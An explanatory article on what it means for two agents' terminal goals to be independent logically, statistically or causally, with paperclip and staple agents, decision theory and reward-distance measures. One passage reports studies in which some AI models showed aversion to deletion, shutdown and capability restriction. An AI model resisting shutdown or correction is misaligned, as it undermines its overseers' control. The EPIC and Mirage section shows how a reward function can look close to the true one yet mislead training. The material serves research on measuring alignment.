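# Logical, statistical and causal independence between terminal goals

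## What it means to call two goals independent

A terminal goal is one that an agent, which may be a person, an organisation or a computer program, wants for its own sake. When two agents have different terminal goals, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often call the goals independent, which can mean one or more of three things. Logical independence means that the world could fulfil both goals, either one alone, or neither, so neither goal entails or excludes the other. Statistical independence means that the goals show no correlation, either across possible outcomes or across a population of agents. Causal independence means that the goals have no shared origin in the agents' training or design. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and it is easy to establish one and then draw a conclusion that depends on another.

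### Terminal and instrumental goals

Terminal goals are also called final goals, as in Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), or intrinsic desires, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009). They differ from instrumental goals, which an agent has because they help to achieve another goal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates the difference between the two kinds of value with someone who wants to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia. That wish depends on a belief about what penicillin does. Someone who came to believe that the drug would kill her would try just as hard to keep it away from her. The wish for her to live does not depend on a belief of this kind. A rough test of whether a want is terminal is therefore whether the agent would still have it if its beliefs about causes and effects changed and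 nothing else did.

A single desire can be both terminal and instrumental. In the encyclopedia's example, a father wants his child to do well partly for the child's sake and partly because he would otherwise lose sleep. The terminal part is whatever would remain of this desire if how the child did had no effect on his sleep.

Telling terminal goals from instrumental ones is harder in practice than the definitions suggest, even for the agent who holds them. English uses "want" for both the penicillin and the sister's life. People who say they want to ban guns may need a moment to notice that they want this to reduce crime, and that they want less crime to save lives. Gloor (2015), in *Means and Ends*, adds that people can mistake an instrumental value for a terminal one when the two reliably occur together, and recommends thought experiments that separate them. For example, someone unsure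 whether they value biodiversity for itself can imagine the loss of a rare rodent species on which nothing else depends.

Agents with very different terminal goals can also want the same means. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists three deliberately unrealistic goals for an AI: calculating digits of pi, filling the universe with diamond, and keeping its own reward button pressed. Factories would help the AI achieve any of these goals.

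### Outcomes and utility functions

Yudkowsky points out a flaw in the penicillin example. If saving the sister somehow caused a black hole to swallow the Earth, the sibling would withhold the drug, so even her survival seems to be desirable only on conditions and therefore not a terminal value. Evaluating outcomes instead of single events avoids this problem. An outcome is a way things could turn out, described completely enough that nothing further follows from it that could matter to the agent's goals. For example, "the sister lives and the Earth survives" is one outcome, and "the sister lives and the Earth is gone" is another.

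A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. In Yudkowsky's simplest version, the sister's survival gets 1 and her death gets 0. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. If she has a 90% chance of living with penicillin and a 30% chance without it, giving the drug scores 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3. Penicillin has no entry in the utility function, so its value comes entirely from the probabilities. If the agent's beliefs about the drug were reversed, the two scores would swap, but the utilities would stay the same.

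Comparing the terminal goals of two agents means comparing their utility functions, and the agents' actions are only indirect evidence of these. Two people who both want less crime may campaign on opposite sides of a gun law because they disagree about its effects, while people with quite different terminal goals may vote the same way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains where utility numbers come from with an example of three holiday destinations. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. This ranking fixes only the order of the utilities, so any three numbers will do as long as Cardiff's is the highest and Amsterdam's the lowest. To find out how far apart the utilities are, one offers the traveller a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raises the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and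 a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam's is 0 and Cardiff's is 1.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, however. Amsterdam could have had 1 and Cardiff 5, and then Bangkok would have had 4. The two sets of numbers describe the same preferences, and a simple formula turns the old utility *u* into the new one *u′*:

*u′* = 4*u* + 1

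In general, an agent's preferences over lotteries determine its utility function only up to scale and zero point. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number and adding a constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves the preferences unchanged. The multiplier must be positive because a negative one would reverse every preference.

Rescaling a utility function does not change the preferences it represents, so without further assumptions, two agents' utility functions cannot show which of them cares more. Two travellers may give identical answers to every question about lotteries even though one would love to visit Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives. For the same reason, a sound test of whether two utility functions are independent must give the same result when either is rescaled.

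### The paperclip agent and the staple agent

One of Bostrom's examples of an AI with a simple, inhuman goal is one that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. A second AI might want only staples. Both products contain steel. Each AI may want steel, factories and its own survival as means to its goal, but neither wants them for their own sake.

Only two facts about an outcome matter to these agents: the number of paperclips, *p*, and the number of staples, *s*. The paperclip agent's utility is *p* and the staple agent's utility is *s*. (By the rule about scale and zero point, 10*p* + 7 would describe the paperclip agent equally well.) These goals come in degrees, so it is not obvious when one counts as fulfilled. Where a yes or no is needed, let the paperclip agent want at least a million paperclips and the staple agent at least a million staples, with a utility of 1 if the agent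 gets them and 0 if it does not. These goals differ from the graded ones because once the paperclip agent has a million paperclips, another one does not increase its utility.

"The goal of the paperclip agent" can refer to any of three things. The first is the goal's content. On most theories, according to the encyclopedia's entry on desire, the content of a desire is a state of affairs. If Nora wants tea, she wants it to be the case that she drinks some, perhaps soon, and a cup that she owns but never drinks would not satisfy her. Some philosophers hold that at least some desires are simply for objects, such as tea itself. The usual view is more useful here because states of affairs can entail or exclude one another and objects cannot. It also requires us to specify which state is wanted, since "paperclips" might stand for the state in which paperclips exist or the state in which this agent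 owns them. Two agents that both want paperclips to exist want the same thing, but if each wants to be the sole owner of all paperclips, at most one can get what it wants, even though they would describe their goals in the same words.

Whether a particular agent has a goal is a separate question from what the goal's content is, and labelling a machine with a goal does not show that the machine has it. Bostrom notes that for an agent to have a set of motivations, the set may need to be functionally integrated with the way the agent makes decisions. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* uses an informal test, under which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A machine that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances presumably has ice cream among its goals. The test is a reasonable way to detect goals of some sort, but it does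 not show that they are terminal. A machine that always made paperclips in order to sell them would also pass, at least while there was a market for them.

A goal also has an origin, the history that led the agent to have it. The origin of instrumental goals is fairly easy to explain, since an agent can derive them from what it already wants. The paperclip agent and the staple agent can each work out that steel would be useful without any common influence on their goals. How terminal goals arise is more contentious. Some human terminal goals may be innate, but devotion to the Columbus Blue Jackets, the encyclopedia's example, plainly is not. For artificial agents, Bostrom considers deliberate design, in which programmers set the goal, and inheritance, in which a digital mind copied from a human brain keeps that human's motivations. Armstrong adds that in practice a specific team, with specific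 methods, will aim for a narrow set of the goals an AI could have.

### Three questions about the pair

A goal of having a million paperclips and a goal of having a million staples can both be fulfilled without contradiction. There may not be enough steel for both, but that depends on supplies, not on the contents of the goals.

Whether two goals go together can be a question about their fulfilment or about who holds them. If steel is plentiful in some possible futures and scarce in others, futures with many paperclips may also tend to have many staples. If every future has the same amount of steel and the agents use it all, more paperclips mean fewer staples. The second question is whether, among all existing agents, those that want paperclips are more likely to want staples too. Studying steel would not help answer this question, which requires a survey of agents.

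Two agents may have got their goals from the same source or from separate ones. For example, one office-supplies company may have built both machines and assigned each of them different products from its catalogue, or two companies that had never heard of each other may have built one machine each.

The answers can differ. Suppose one company built both machines, and they share a fixed stock of steel. Their goals then have a common origin, and the content of one goal doesn't exclude the other, but across the possible ways of dividing the steel, each machine does better as the other does worse. If the machines had unconnected makers, only the answer about origin would change. Writers on AI often use "independent" for all three relations, so readers have to work out from context which one a writer has supported.

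The literature uses "independent" in several senses. When Bostrom writes of the independence of intelligence and final goals, he means, roughly, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. This is his orthogonality thesis, and it concerns a single agent's intelligence and goals, not the goals of two agents. Armstrong glosses "orthogonal" as varying independently, which sounds statistical, but the thesis he defends is about which agents can exist. In *Utility Engineering*, a study of preferences in AI systems, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) use the word in three ways: for goals that an AI might adopt regardless of what its user intends, for the way they sampled preferences, and for a statistical assumption about the utilities of two outcomes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) calls terminal goals "intrinsic and independent", apparently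 in the sense that their value does not derive from anything else, which makes every terminal goal independent by definition. Decision theory also has an axiom called Independence, under which a preference between two lotteries should not depend on whatever the lotteries have in common.

### Measured preferences in present AI systems

The paperclip agent has its terminal goal by definition. Claims about an actual AI system's terminal goals usually rest on measured preferences, which may not be terminal.

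Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They made 23 large language models choose between pairs of these outcomes, and repeated the questions with the options in reverse order. They then fitted utilities that predicted how often a model would pick one outcome over another. The larger models gave very consistent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

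Orderly preferences can still be preferences for means rather than ends, and the same study has evidence that some of them are. The researchers wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations that could lead, with given probabilities, to two final ones. They checked whether a model's utilities for all four situations fitted a pattern in which the value of each starting situation comes from the final situations it could lead to. Larger models fitted this pattern better, and the effect disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. So a utility fitted to a model's answers can mix what the model values as an end with what it values for its consequences.

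*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tried to test whether models avoid deletion, shutdown and restrictions on their capabilities only to protect their later performance in a game. If so, the aversion should fade once a model learns that the game is in its final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's aversion did not fade, and Claude models changed their choices in the direction opposite to the prediction. GPT-5's results partly supported the prediction. Its response to capability restriction lost statistical significance, although the estimated effect only shrank from −0.20 to −0.16, and its responses to deletion and shutdown remained significant. These results don't show that the aversion is terminal, because a model might have purposes beyond the game.

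It is also unclear how much such measurements reveal about behaviour. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's deployment context changes its preferences, and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a gap between measured utilities and behaviour across a range of recent models, though not the most advanced ones. One response is to infer preferences from consequential choices under uncertainty. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred this way describe models' later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences.

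Better prediction does not separate ends from means, however. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses the same difficulty in the other direction, using the example of an AI assistant that learns a person's goals by watching her choose between ice cream and vegetables. If she takes the vegetables, she may like them, or she may want the good health she expects from them. Common methods of learning from choices tend to attribute the value of the expected health to the vegetables themselves. The paper constructs a case in which even a slight confusion of this kind leads the assistant to very bad results.

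Suppose someone gave the paperclip agent and the staple agent a long questionnaire, mostly about the price of steel, the reliability of the electricity supply, the number of factories and their own continued operation. The two would agree on nearly every item and differ only on the few that mentioned paperclips or staples. Their high overall agreement would therefore be poor evidence about their terminal goals.

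## Logical independence: no goal entails or excludes another

Two yes-or-no goals are logically independent if all four combinations of success and failure are consistent, as they are for the goals of having at least a million paperclips and at least a million staples. If any of these combinations were impossible, the goals would depend on each other in a particular way:

| Paperclip goal | Staple goal | If no consistent outcome were like this |
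|---|---|---|
| succeeds | succeeds | The goals would exclude each other |
| succeeds | fails | The paperclip goal would entail the staple goal |
| fails | succeeds | The staple goal would entail the paperclip goal |
| fails | fails | The failure of either goal would entail the success of the other |

The last row, where both goals fail, is easy to overlook. Suppose one agent wants at least a million paperclips and another wants fewer than two million. Both can succeed, and neither goal entails the other, since three million paperclips would satisfy only the first agent and ten would satisfy only the second. But the goals are not independent, because any number of paperclips satisfies at least one agent.

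A goal that cannot succeed, or cannot fail, is not logically independent of any other goal. For example, an AI that wanted to write down the last digit of pi could not succeed, because pi has no last digit. Of the four combinations of success and failure for its goal and another agent's, the two in which the AI succeeds would be impossible, whatever the other agent wanted.

### What stays fixed

Whether an outcome is consistent depends on what one holds fixed while imagining it. In this table, each row keeps fixed everything in the rows above it and adds something:

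| What stays fixed | Two goals that now exclude each other |
|---|---|
| Logic alone | There are a million paperclips; there are not a million paperclips |
| The meanings of words | The factory wall is red all over; the same wall is blue all over |
| The laws of nature | A ship is on Earth at noon; the same ship is on Mars one minute later |
| Present resources | Paperclips that need 60 units of steel; staples that need another 60, from a stock of 100 |

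Each addition can only remove outcomes, so goals that exclude each other on one row exclude each other on every row below. An addition can also create entailments. If the agents are certain to use up the 100 units of steel, then whenever the paperclip agent gets fewer than 60, the staple agent gets more than 40.

The gap between the first two rows troubled the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein for years. In his *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), the simplest statements about the world, which he called elementary propositions, are all logically independent, so each can be true or false whatever the others are. Statements about colour seem to conflict with this view. "This point is red" and "this point is blue" seem to be elementary, and they cannot both be true, yet neither contains a "not" that would make them formally contradictory. Wittgenstein replied that the impossibility was still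 logical and that further analysis would show this. He compared it with the fact that a particle cannot have two velocities or be in two places at once.

Frank Ramsey objected in a 1923 review that this only moves the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wittgenstein’s Logical Atomism* (2004), his point was that "no particle is in two places at once" doesn't look like a truth of logic either. Wittgenstein knew about this problem and expected to solve it.

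By 1929 Wittgenstein no longer thought that statements of degree, such as "this has two units of brightness", could be analysed further. *Some Remarks on Logical Form* argues that this statement cannot mean "this has one unit, and this has one unit", because saying the same thing twice adds nothing. If the two units were different, we could ask which of them a thing with only one unit has, which is absurd. Wittgenstein concluded that statements of degree exclude one another without contradicting one another. In his notation, the truth table for two such statements omits the row in which both are true.

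The same thing happens with goals. If one agent wants the factory at exactly 18 degrees and another wants it at exactly 25, the sentences stating these goals don't formally contradict each other, but no outcome satisfies both agents. The content of a goal is a state of affairs, not a sentence, so it seems best to hold the meanings of words fixed when testing for logical independence. The temperature goals then exclude each other, while the paperclip and staple goals remain independent.

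Logical independence differs from joint feasibility, which means that the goals can all succeed given the laws of nature and the resources available. Those resources may change from one week to the next. A delivery of steel can make two goals jointly feasible, but it cannot make them logically independent if they were not already.

### More than two goals

Goals that are independent in pairs may not be independent as a group. Suppose a third agent wants drawing pins, and each of the three goals needs 40 units from a shared stock of 100. Any two agents can succeed together, using 80 units, so every pair of goals passes the four-row test. But all three would need 120 units, so they cannot all succeed. The other seven combinations of success and failure are possible.

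Checking larger groups does not remove the difficulty. If ten agents need 11 units each, any nine of them can succeed with 99 units, but all ten would need 110.

The problem can also arise without scarcity. Suppose the third agent is a meddler who wants exactly one of the other two agents to succeed. Whether or not the paperclip goal succeeds, the staple goal can still succeed or fail, so the meddler's goal can too. The meddler's goal is therefore independent of the paperclip goal and, by the same reasoning, of the staple goal. But the three goals cannot all succeed, however much steel there is.

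For *n* goals, then, logical independence requires all 2ⁿ combinations to be consistent. Ten goals have 1,024 combinations and only 45 pairs.

### Divergent requirements

Software engineers face a version of this problem whenever a system has several requirements. Requirements engineering, the work of establishing what a system should do, has formal definitions for it. Besides goals that are inconsistent outright, engineers recognise goals that "diverge", meaning that they can all succeed in some circumstances but not in others. Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues (2016), in *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking*, use a definition of divergence that goes back to van Lamsweerde and colleagues (1998). It holds fixed a set of domain properties, which are facts about the setting such as natural laws. Goals diverge if there is some further circumstance, called a boundary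 condition, such that:

- the domain properties, the boundary condition and all the goals are together inconsistent;
- dropping any one of the goals restores consistency;
- the boundary condition is not merely the statement that the goals do not all succeed.

Their example is the controller of a pump in a mine. One goal is to keep the pump off when there is methane, which could explode. The other is to keep it on when the water is high, to prevent flooding. The controller can always satisfy both goals in a mine where the water never rises, but it must violate one if there is high water and methane at the same time.

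A check that looks for a single history in which both goals succeed will find one where the mine stays dry and miss the conflict. Degiovanni and colleagues' program instead builds a graph of all the ways the goals could hold together, deletes the contradictory branches, and treats whatever falls outside the remaining graph as a possible boundary condition. It must then check separately that dropping a goal would restore consistency.

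The pump's two goals are logically independent because each combination of success and failure has at least one consistent outcome, which is all the four-row test requires. The test doesn't measure how common or important the outcomes are in which both goals succeed. Engineers sometimes call divergence a kind of conflict, but by conflict they mean a relation between requirements, which need not involve hostile or wasteful behaviour.

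The three goals that need 40 units of steel each also fit the definition. With "the stock is 100 units" as the boundary condition, all three together are inconsistent, and dropping any one leaves a consistent pair. If an engineer instead listed the size of the stock among the domain properties, the goals would be inconsistent with the domain from the start. *ACoRe* (Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that searches for ways to rewrite diverging goals, and the scores it gives depend on this choice. A set of goals scores 1 if it is consistent with the domain properties, 0.5 if it is consistent only without them, and 0 if it is inconsistent by itself. The steel goals would score 0.5 with the stock in the domain and 1 without it.

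Colour exclusion affects this kind of scoring too. The formal language of these programs represents "the wall is red" and "the wall is blue" as two unrelated letters, so the two goals get a perfect score unless an engineer adds a domain property that the wall cannot be both.

For the mine, ACoRe can produce the same two repairs that other researchers had worked out by hand. Under one repair, the pump turns on for high water only if there is no methane. Under the other, it turns off for methane only if the water is not high. Each repair weakens one of the goals, which is acceptable when a designer is free to revise them. Weakening a terminal goal, however, would mean changing what one of the agents wants for its own sake.

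### Goals that come in degrees

The paperclip agent and the staple agent originally had the goal of having as many of their products as possible. These goals can be achieved to different degrees, so neither can entail the other in the ordinary sense. There are two natural ways to extend the definition to cover them.

One definition requires every pair of utility levels to be attainable. The goals are independent if, for any utility level the paperclip agent gets in some outcome and any level the staple agent gets in the same outcome or a different one, there is a single outcome in which the agents get exactly those two levels. Rescaling either utility function changes the numbers assigned to the levels but not which combinations are attainable. If each utility function has only the values 0 and 1, the requirement is the same as the four-row test.

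The other candidate is to require only that some outcome be best for both agents. The two criteria often disagree:

| Situation | Is every pair of levels attainable? | Is one outcome best for both? |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent has its own steel, enough for 500 items | Yes | Yes |
| The agents share steel for 1,000 items | No | No |
| There is no limit on steel or anything else | Yes | No, because neither agent has a best outcome |
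| Both agents want paperclips, from a limited stock | No | Yes |

The last row rules out the second candidate as a definition of independence. Two agents that both want paperclips agree about which outcome is best, but only because their utilities always rise and fall together. A shared best outcome shows that graded goals are compatible, which corresponds to the first row of the four-row test. To match the whole test, every pair of utility levels must be attainable.

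Logical independence is a strict standard, because one impossible combination is enough to rule it out. Suppose each of two machines can make at most 1,000 items and there is steel for 1,999 in total. The only impossible outcome is that both make 1,000, but the goals fail the test just as they would with far less steel. How closely the shortage links the two outputs is a statistical question that depends on how probable each division of the steel is.

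Yes-or-no goals can remain independent even when resources are limited. With steel for 1,000 items, wanting at least 100 paperclips and wanting at least 100 staples are independent, since the agents can make 100 of each, 100 of one and none of the other, or nothing at all. The same holds for any two targets that add up to no more than 1,000. Targets of 600 each exclude each other. The conflict is worse if each agent wants as many as possible, because 1,000 paperclips leave no steel for staples. An argument that two agents can both get what they want may therefore succeed for modest targets and fail for maximisers, although the agents want the same two products in both cases.

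What a maximising goal requires also depends on what is feasible. "At least 100 paperclips" requires the same thing however much steel there is. "As many paperclips as possible", read as a yes-or-no goal, requires 1,000 paperclips when there is steel for 1,000 and 2,000 when there is steel for 2,000. So nobody can tell whether two maximising goals exclude each other without knowing what is possible.

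### The same prize and the same team

Suppose Ann and Ben each want to win a prize that only one person can win. Their goals have the same wording but different contents, as do the goals of two agents that each want to own all the paperclips. The goals are symmetric, because swapping the names turns one into the other, and they exclude each other. Wittgenstein's example of exclusion has the same structure, since Brown and Jones cannot both be sitting in a chair with room for one.

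If there are other competitors, Ann and Ben may both lose. If there are none and somebody must win, one goal succeeds exactly when the other fails, so two of the four combinations are impossible instead of one.

Two team-mates who want their team to win have identical goals, not merely symmetric ones. Each goal entails the other, so they are no more independent than the goals of the two rivals, which exclude each other. If Ann instead wants the team to win with her scoring the winning goal, and Ben wants the same for himself, each of their wishes still entails that the team wins, but the two wishes may well exclude each other, as they do if only one player can score the winning goal.

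Symmetry alone does not settle whether goals are compatible. Ann's wish for a good dinner for herself and Ben's wish for one for himself are symmetric and logically independent. Two copies of the same AI, each wanting to preserve itself, would also have symmetric goals, but whether both could succeed would depend on the circumstances.

### Goals about another agent's goal

An agent can also want another agent to get what it wants. Suppose Ann wants a million paperclips, and Ben wants Ann to get whatever she wants. If we hold fixed that Ann wants paperclips, each goal entails the other. But it is logically possible for Ann to want staples and get a million paperclips instead. Ben's goal would then fail even though there are a million paperclips, so his goal is logically independent of there being a million paperclips. If Ben has instead adopted Ann's goal as his own, and just wants there to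 be a million paperclips, the two goals have the same content.

Spite works the same way. If Ben wants Ann's goal to fail, whatever it is, then as long as Ann wants a million paperclips, exactly one of them succeeds. If she came to want something else, he would want that to fail instead.

Some goals of this kind have no coherent content. Suppose Ann's only goal is that Ben's goal fails, and Ben's only goal is that Ann's succeeds. If Ann's goal succeeds, Ben's fails, which means that Ann's fails. If Ann's fails, Ben's succeeds, which means that Ann's succeeds. Two pure altruists who each want only the other's goal to succeed avoid this contradiction, but nothing determines whether either goal succeeds. The four-row test applies only if at least one of the goals is about something other than the success or failure of goals.

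Concern for another agent can also be partial. Suppose the staple agent's utility is the number of staples plus half the number of paperclips. It still cares mostly about staples, but once there are 1,000 paperclips, its utility cannot be below 500. Some pairs of utility levels are therefore impossible, so the two graded goals are no longer independent, even with unlimited steel.

### Whether two agents can have the goals

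Ann and Ben can both want to win a prize that only one of them can win. A proof that two goals cannot both be achieved therefore does not settle whether agents with those goals can exist at the same time.

For rivals, experience settles the matter. The general claim, that no goal in one agent requires or rules out any goal in another, needs a philosophical argument, and one can start from David Hume's denial of necessary connections. Hume, in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, argued that no object, considered in itself, implies the existence of any other. We can separate any two distinct ideas, he reasoned, and so conceive of one thing without the other. For Hume, whatever we can clearly conceive is possible. He was writing about causes and effects, but philosophers now use the principle much more widely, usually in the form that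 there are no necessary connections between distinct existences. (Bostrom's appeal to Hume concerns a different doctrine, about whether beliefs alone can motivate.)

The paperclip agent's desire for paperclips and the staple agent's desire for staples are states of two different machines. If these states are distinct existences, either could exist with or without the other. The same would be true of any pair of goals, including goals whose contents exclude or entail each other. Every combination would then be possible, but this gives no reason to think that all the combinations are equally common or that any of them is likely.

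deRosset (2009), in *Production and Necessity*, observes that philosophers use the Humean claim often and argue for it less often. One objection comes from sets. As *Hume’s Principle for Humeans* (2012) puts the difficulty, a set is one thing and its member is another, and yet the set cannot exist unless the member does. Anyone who believes in sets therefore seems to have to accept at least some necessary connections between distinct things.

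A Humean could respond by restricting the principle to pairs in which neither thing is made up of, or defined by, the other. The restricted principle would still cover two separately built machines, but it might not cover every pair of agents, since organisations have goals too. If a committee wants something only when most of its members have voted for it, then its having that goal entails something about how they voted. What the committee wants may therefore not be wholly separable from how its chair votes, even though the two are different agents.

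## Statistical independence across outcomes

Whether the paperclip agent and the staple agent tend to do well together depends on which outcomes are likely. An outcome distribution gives each outcome a probability. Under such a distribution, the paperclip agent's utility *U* and the staple agent's utility *V* are random variables, numbers whose values depend on which outcome occurs. There are several statistical ways to compare them.

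The simplest comparison is covariance. For each outcome, take the amount by which *U* exceeds its average and the amount by which *V* exceeds its average, and multiply the two. The covariance is the average of these products. If E stands for an average weighted by the outcomes' probabilities, then:

cov(*U*, *V*) = E[(*U* − E[*U*]) × (*V* − E[*V*])]

This is positive if outcomes that are better than average for one agent tend to be better than average for the other. The correlation divides the covariance by the two standard deviations, which measure how widely each utility varies:

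corr(*U*, *V*) = cov(*U*, *V*) / (sd(*U*) × sd(*V*))

Correlation lies between −1 and 1, and reaches either limit only if a graph of *V* against *U* is a straight line. Full statistical independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. It requires that, for every value *u* of one utility and every value *v* of the other,

P(*U* = *u* and *V* = *v*) = P(*U* = *u*) × P(*V* = *v*)

Learning how well one agent did would then leave the probabilities for the other unchanged.

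Correlation does not depend on the scale or zero point of either utility function, as a sound test requires. Replacing *p* with 10*p* + 7 as the paperclip agent's utility multiplies both the covariance and the standard deviation of *U* by ten, so the correlation stays the same. The size of a covariance means little by itself because it changes with the scale of the utility functions.

### Three supplies of steel

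Suppose each agent's utility is the number of items it gets, and every outcome listed in a row of this table is equally likely:

| Supply of steel | Outcomes (paperclips, staples) | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate supplies, each enough for 0 or 100 items | (0, 0), (0, 100), (100, 0), (100, 100) | 0 | 0 |
| One stock, enough for 100 items | (0, 100), (50, 50), (100, 0) | −1,667 | −1 |
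| One stock, enough for 0, 100 or 200 items, shared equally | (0, 0), (50, 50), (100, 100) | 1,667 | 1 |

In the first row, the utilities are also fully independent, since each of the four combinations has probability 1/4, which is 1/2 × 1/2. In the other two rows, each utility determines the other.

The agents want the same things in all three rows. A correlation therefore depends on both the pair of utility functions and the distribution, and "these goals are uncorrelated" is an incomplete statement until someone names the distribution. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) defines alignment between a person affected by a decision and whoever controls it as the correlation of their objectives under a declared probability measure.

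The same definition requires both objectives to vary. If every outcome in the distribution has at least 100 paperclips, an agent that wants only 100 has the same utility in all of them. The standard deviation of its utility is zero, so the formula for correlation would divide by zero. The agent's utility is statistically independent of everyone else's, but only because the agent is indifferent between all the outcomes in the distribution.

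### Zero correlation without independence

Two agents' utilities can have zero covariance and still be statistically dependent. For example, a dial is equally likely to be set to −1, 0 or 1. One agent's utility is the setting, *X*, and the other's is *X*². The average of *X* is 0, so the covariance is the average of *X* × *X*², which is (−1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0. But the first agent's utility determines the second's. *X* = 0 and *X*² = 1 never occur together, whereas if the utilities were independent, they would do so with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9.

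If the first agent controls the dial, it chooses 1, which also gives the second agent its best possible result. If the second agent's utility were instead −*X*², it would like the middle setting best. The correlation would still be 0, but the first agent's choice would give the second agent its worst result. Two agents whose utilities have zero correlation can therefore either agree or sharply disagree about the first agent's favourite outcome.

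If two yes-or-no goals have zero covariance, they are statistically independent. With utilities of 0 and 1, the covariance equals the probability that both goals succeed minus the product of their separate probabilities of success. If that difference is zero, the probability of each of the other three combinations of success and failure is also the product of the separate probabilities.

Three or more goals can be statistically independent in pairs but not as a group. Suppose the paperclip and staple goals each succeed with probability 1/2, independently, and the meddler again wants exactly one of them to succeed. All three pairs of goals are statistically independent, but the outcomes of any two goals determine the third.

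### High correlation with one disastrous outcome

Suppose there are 100 equally likely outcomes, and the first agent gives outcome n a score of n. The second agent gives the same scores, except that it gives outcome 100 a score of 0. Each agent's scores have a variance of 833.25, and the covariance is 783.75, so the correlation is about 0.94. If the first agent can choose the outcome, it picks outcome 100, which is the worst one for the second agent.

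With *n* outcomes arranged in this way, the correlation is (*n* − 5)/(*n* + 1), which is 0.45 for ten outcomes and 0.994 for a thousand. Adding outcomes on which the agents agree brings the correlation closer to 1 but doesn't benefit the second agent, because the first agent will never choose any of them.

If the second agent chooses instead, it picks outcome 99, and the first agent gets 99 rather than 100. So the harm depends heavily on which agent is in control, even though the correlation between *U* and *V* is symmetric.

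Counting the pairs of outcomes that the agents rank the same way does not reveal the problem either. They agree on 4,851 of the 4,950 pairs, so Kendall's correlation (agreeing pairs minus disagreeing pairs, divided by all pairs) is 0.96. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs and Measuring their Alignment* (2025) proposes a similar measure of a language model's alignment with a user, the proportion of the user's strict preferences that the model's choices do not violate. If the second agent were the user and the first were the model, the score would be 98%.

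The result is very different for a measure based only on what an agent would choose. The best-response distance in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) is the difference in true score between the best available option and the option that scores highest on an estimated scale. If we take the second agent's scores as true and the first agent's as the estimate, the distance is 99, the largest possible. The paper calls this the weakest of its measures because two agents need only agree on the best option to pass. The agents in this example fail that test, although they do well on measures that seem more demanding.

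### Distances between reward functions

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns from numerical rewards, often have a program learn a reward function from people's choices. They then need to compare goals to find out how far the learned reward function is from the intended one. A reward function scores each transition, or step from one state of the environment to another. The agent tries to maximise the total, with later rewards usually counting for less.

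Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). A policy is a rule for choosing actions. EPIC's last step converts a correlation between rewards into a "Pearson distance":

distance = √((1 − correlation) / 2)

The distance is 0 for a correlation of 1, about 0.71 for a correlation of 0, and 1 for a correlation of −1. A distance of 0.71 therefore means that the rewards are uncorrelated, not strongly opposed. The two agents with the 100 outcomes would be only 0.17 apart.

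Before this step, EPIC removes a kind of difference that does not affect which policies are best. Suppose one reward function pays a robot for reaching a door, and another also pays a point for each metre towards the door and deducts a point for each metre back. Without discounting, the extra points add up to the same total on every route from a given starting place to the door, so they cannot change which route is best. The general form of such a bonus, known as potential shaping, is

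*γΦ*(next state) − *Φ*(present state)

where *Φ* is any function that gives each state a number and *γ* is the discount factor. To cancel it, EPIC takes the reward for each transition, adds the discounted average reward for transitions out of the new state, and subtracts the average reward for transitions out of the old one. It also subtracts a constant.

The correction matters in practice. Gleave and colleagues used a simulated task in which an agent moves along a line and tries to reach the origin. They compared a reward for this task with a shaped version of it, and EPIC correctly gave a distance of less than 0.001. A simpler method, which correlates the total rewards of whole episodes, gave a distance of 0.56 because the shaping changes an episode's total by an amount that depends on where the episode starts.

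EPIC still needs a distribution over transitions, and Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function, Mirage, to exploit this. The task is to steer around a wall to a goal. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it pays more than the goal does. The measured distance between the two depended on whose movements supplied the transitions:

| Source of transitions | EPIC distance from Mirage to the true reward |
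|---|---|
| An expert that heads for the goal | 0.00005 |
| An agent that moves at random | 0.017 |
| A mixture of the two | 0.397 |

The random agent rarely found the spot, and the expert had even less reason to go there. Under the random agent's distribution, Mirage appeared closer to the true reward than a learned reward function that produced nearly expert behaviour. But agents trained on Mirage averaged a total true reward of −30.4, against −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward itself, so the problem of the 100 outcomes also occurred in a trained system.

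A theorem in the same paper explains what went wrong. EPIC distance limits how much an agent can lose by following the best policy for the wrong reward, but the limit is proportional to a number *K*. *K* must be large enough that no transition is more than *K* times as probable under either reward's best policy as it is in the chosen distribution. If the distribution makes 100 outcomes equally likely and the agent is certain to pick a particular one, the corresponding number is 100. If the distribution gives zero probability to a transition that could occur under either best policy, no finite *K* is large enough and the theorem gives no limit on the loss.

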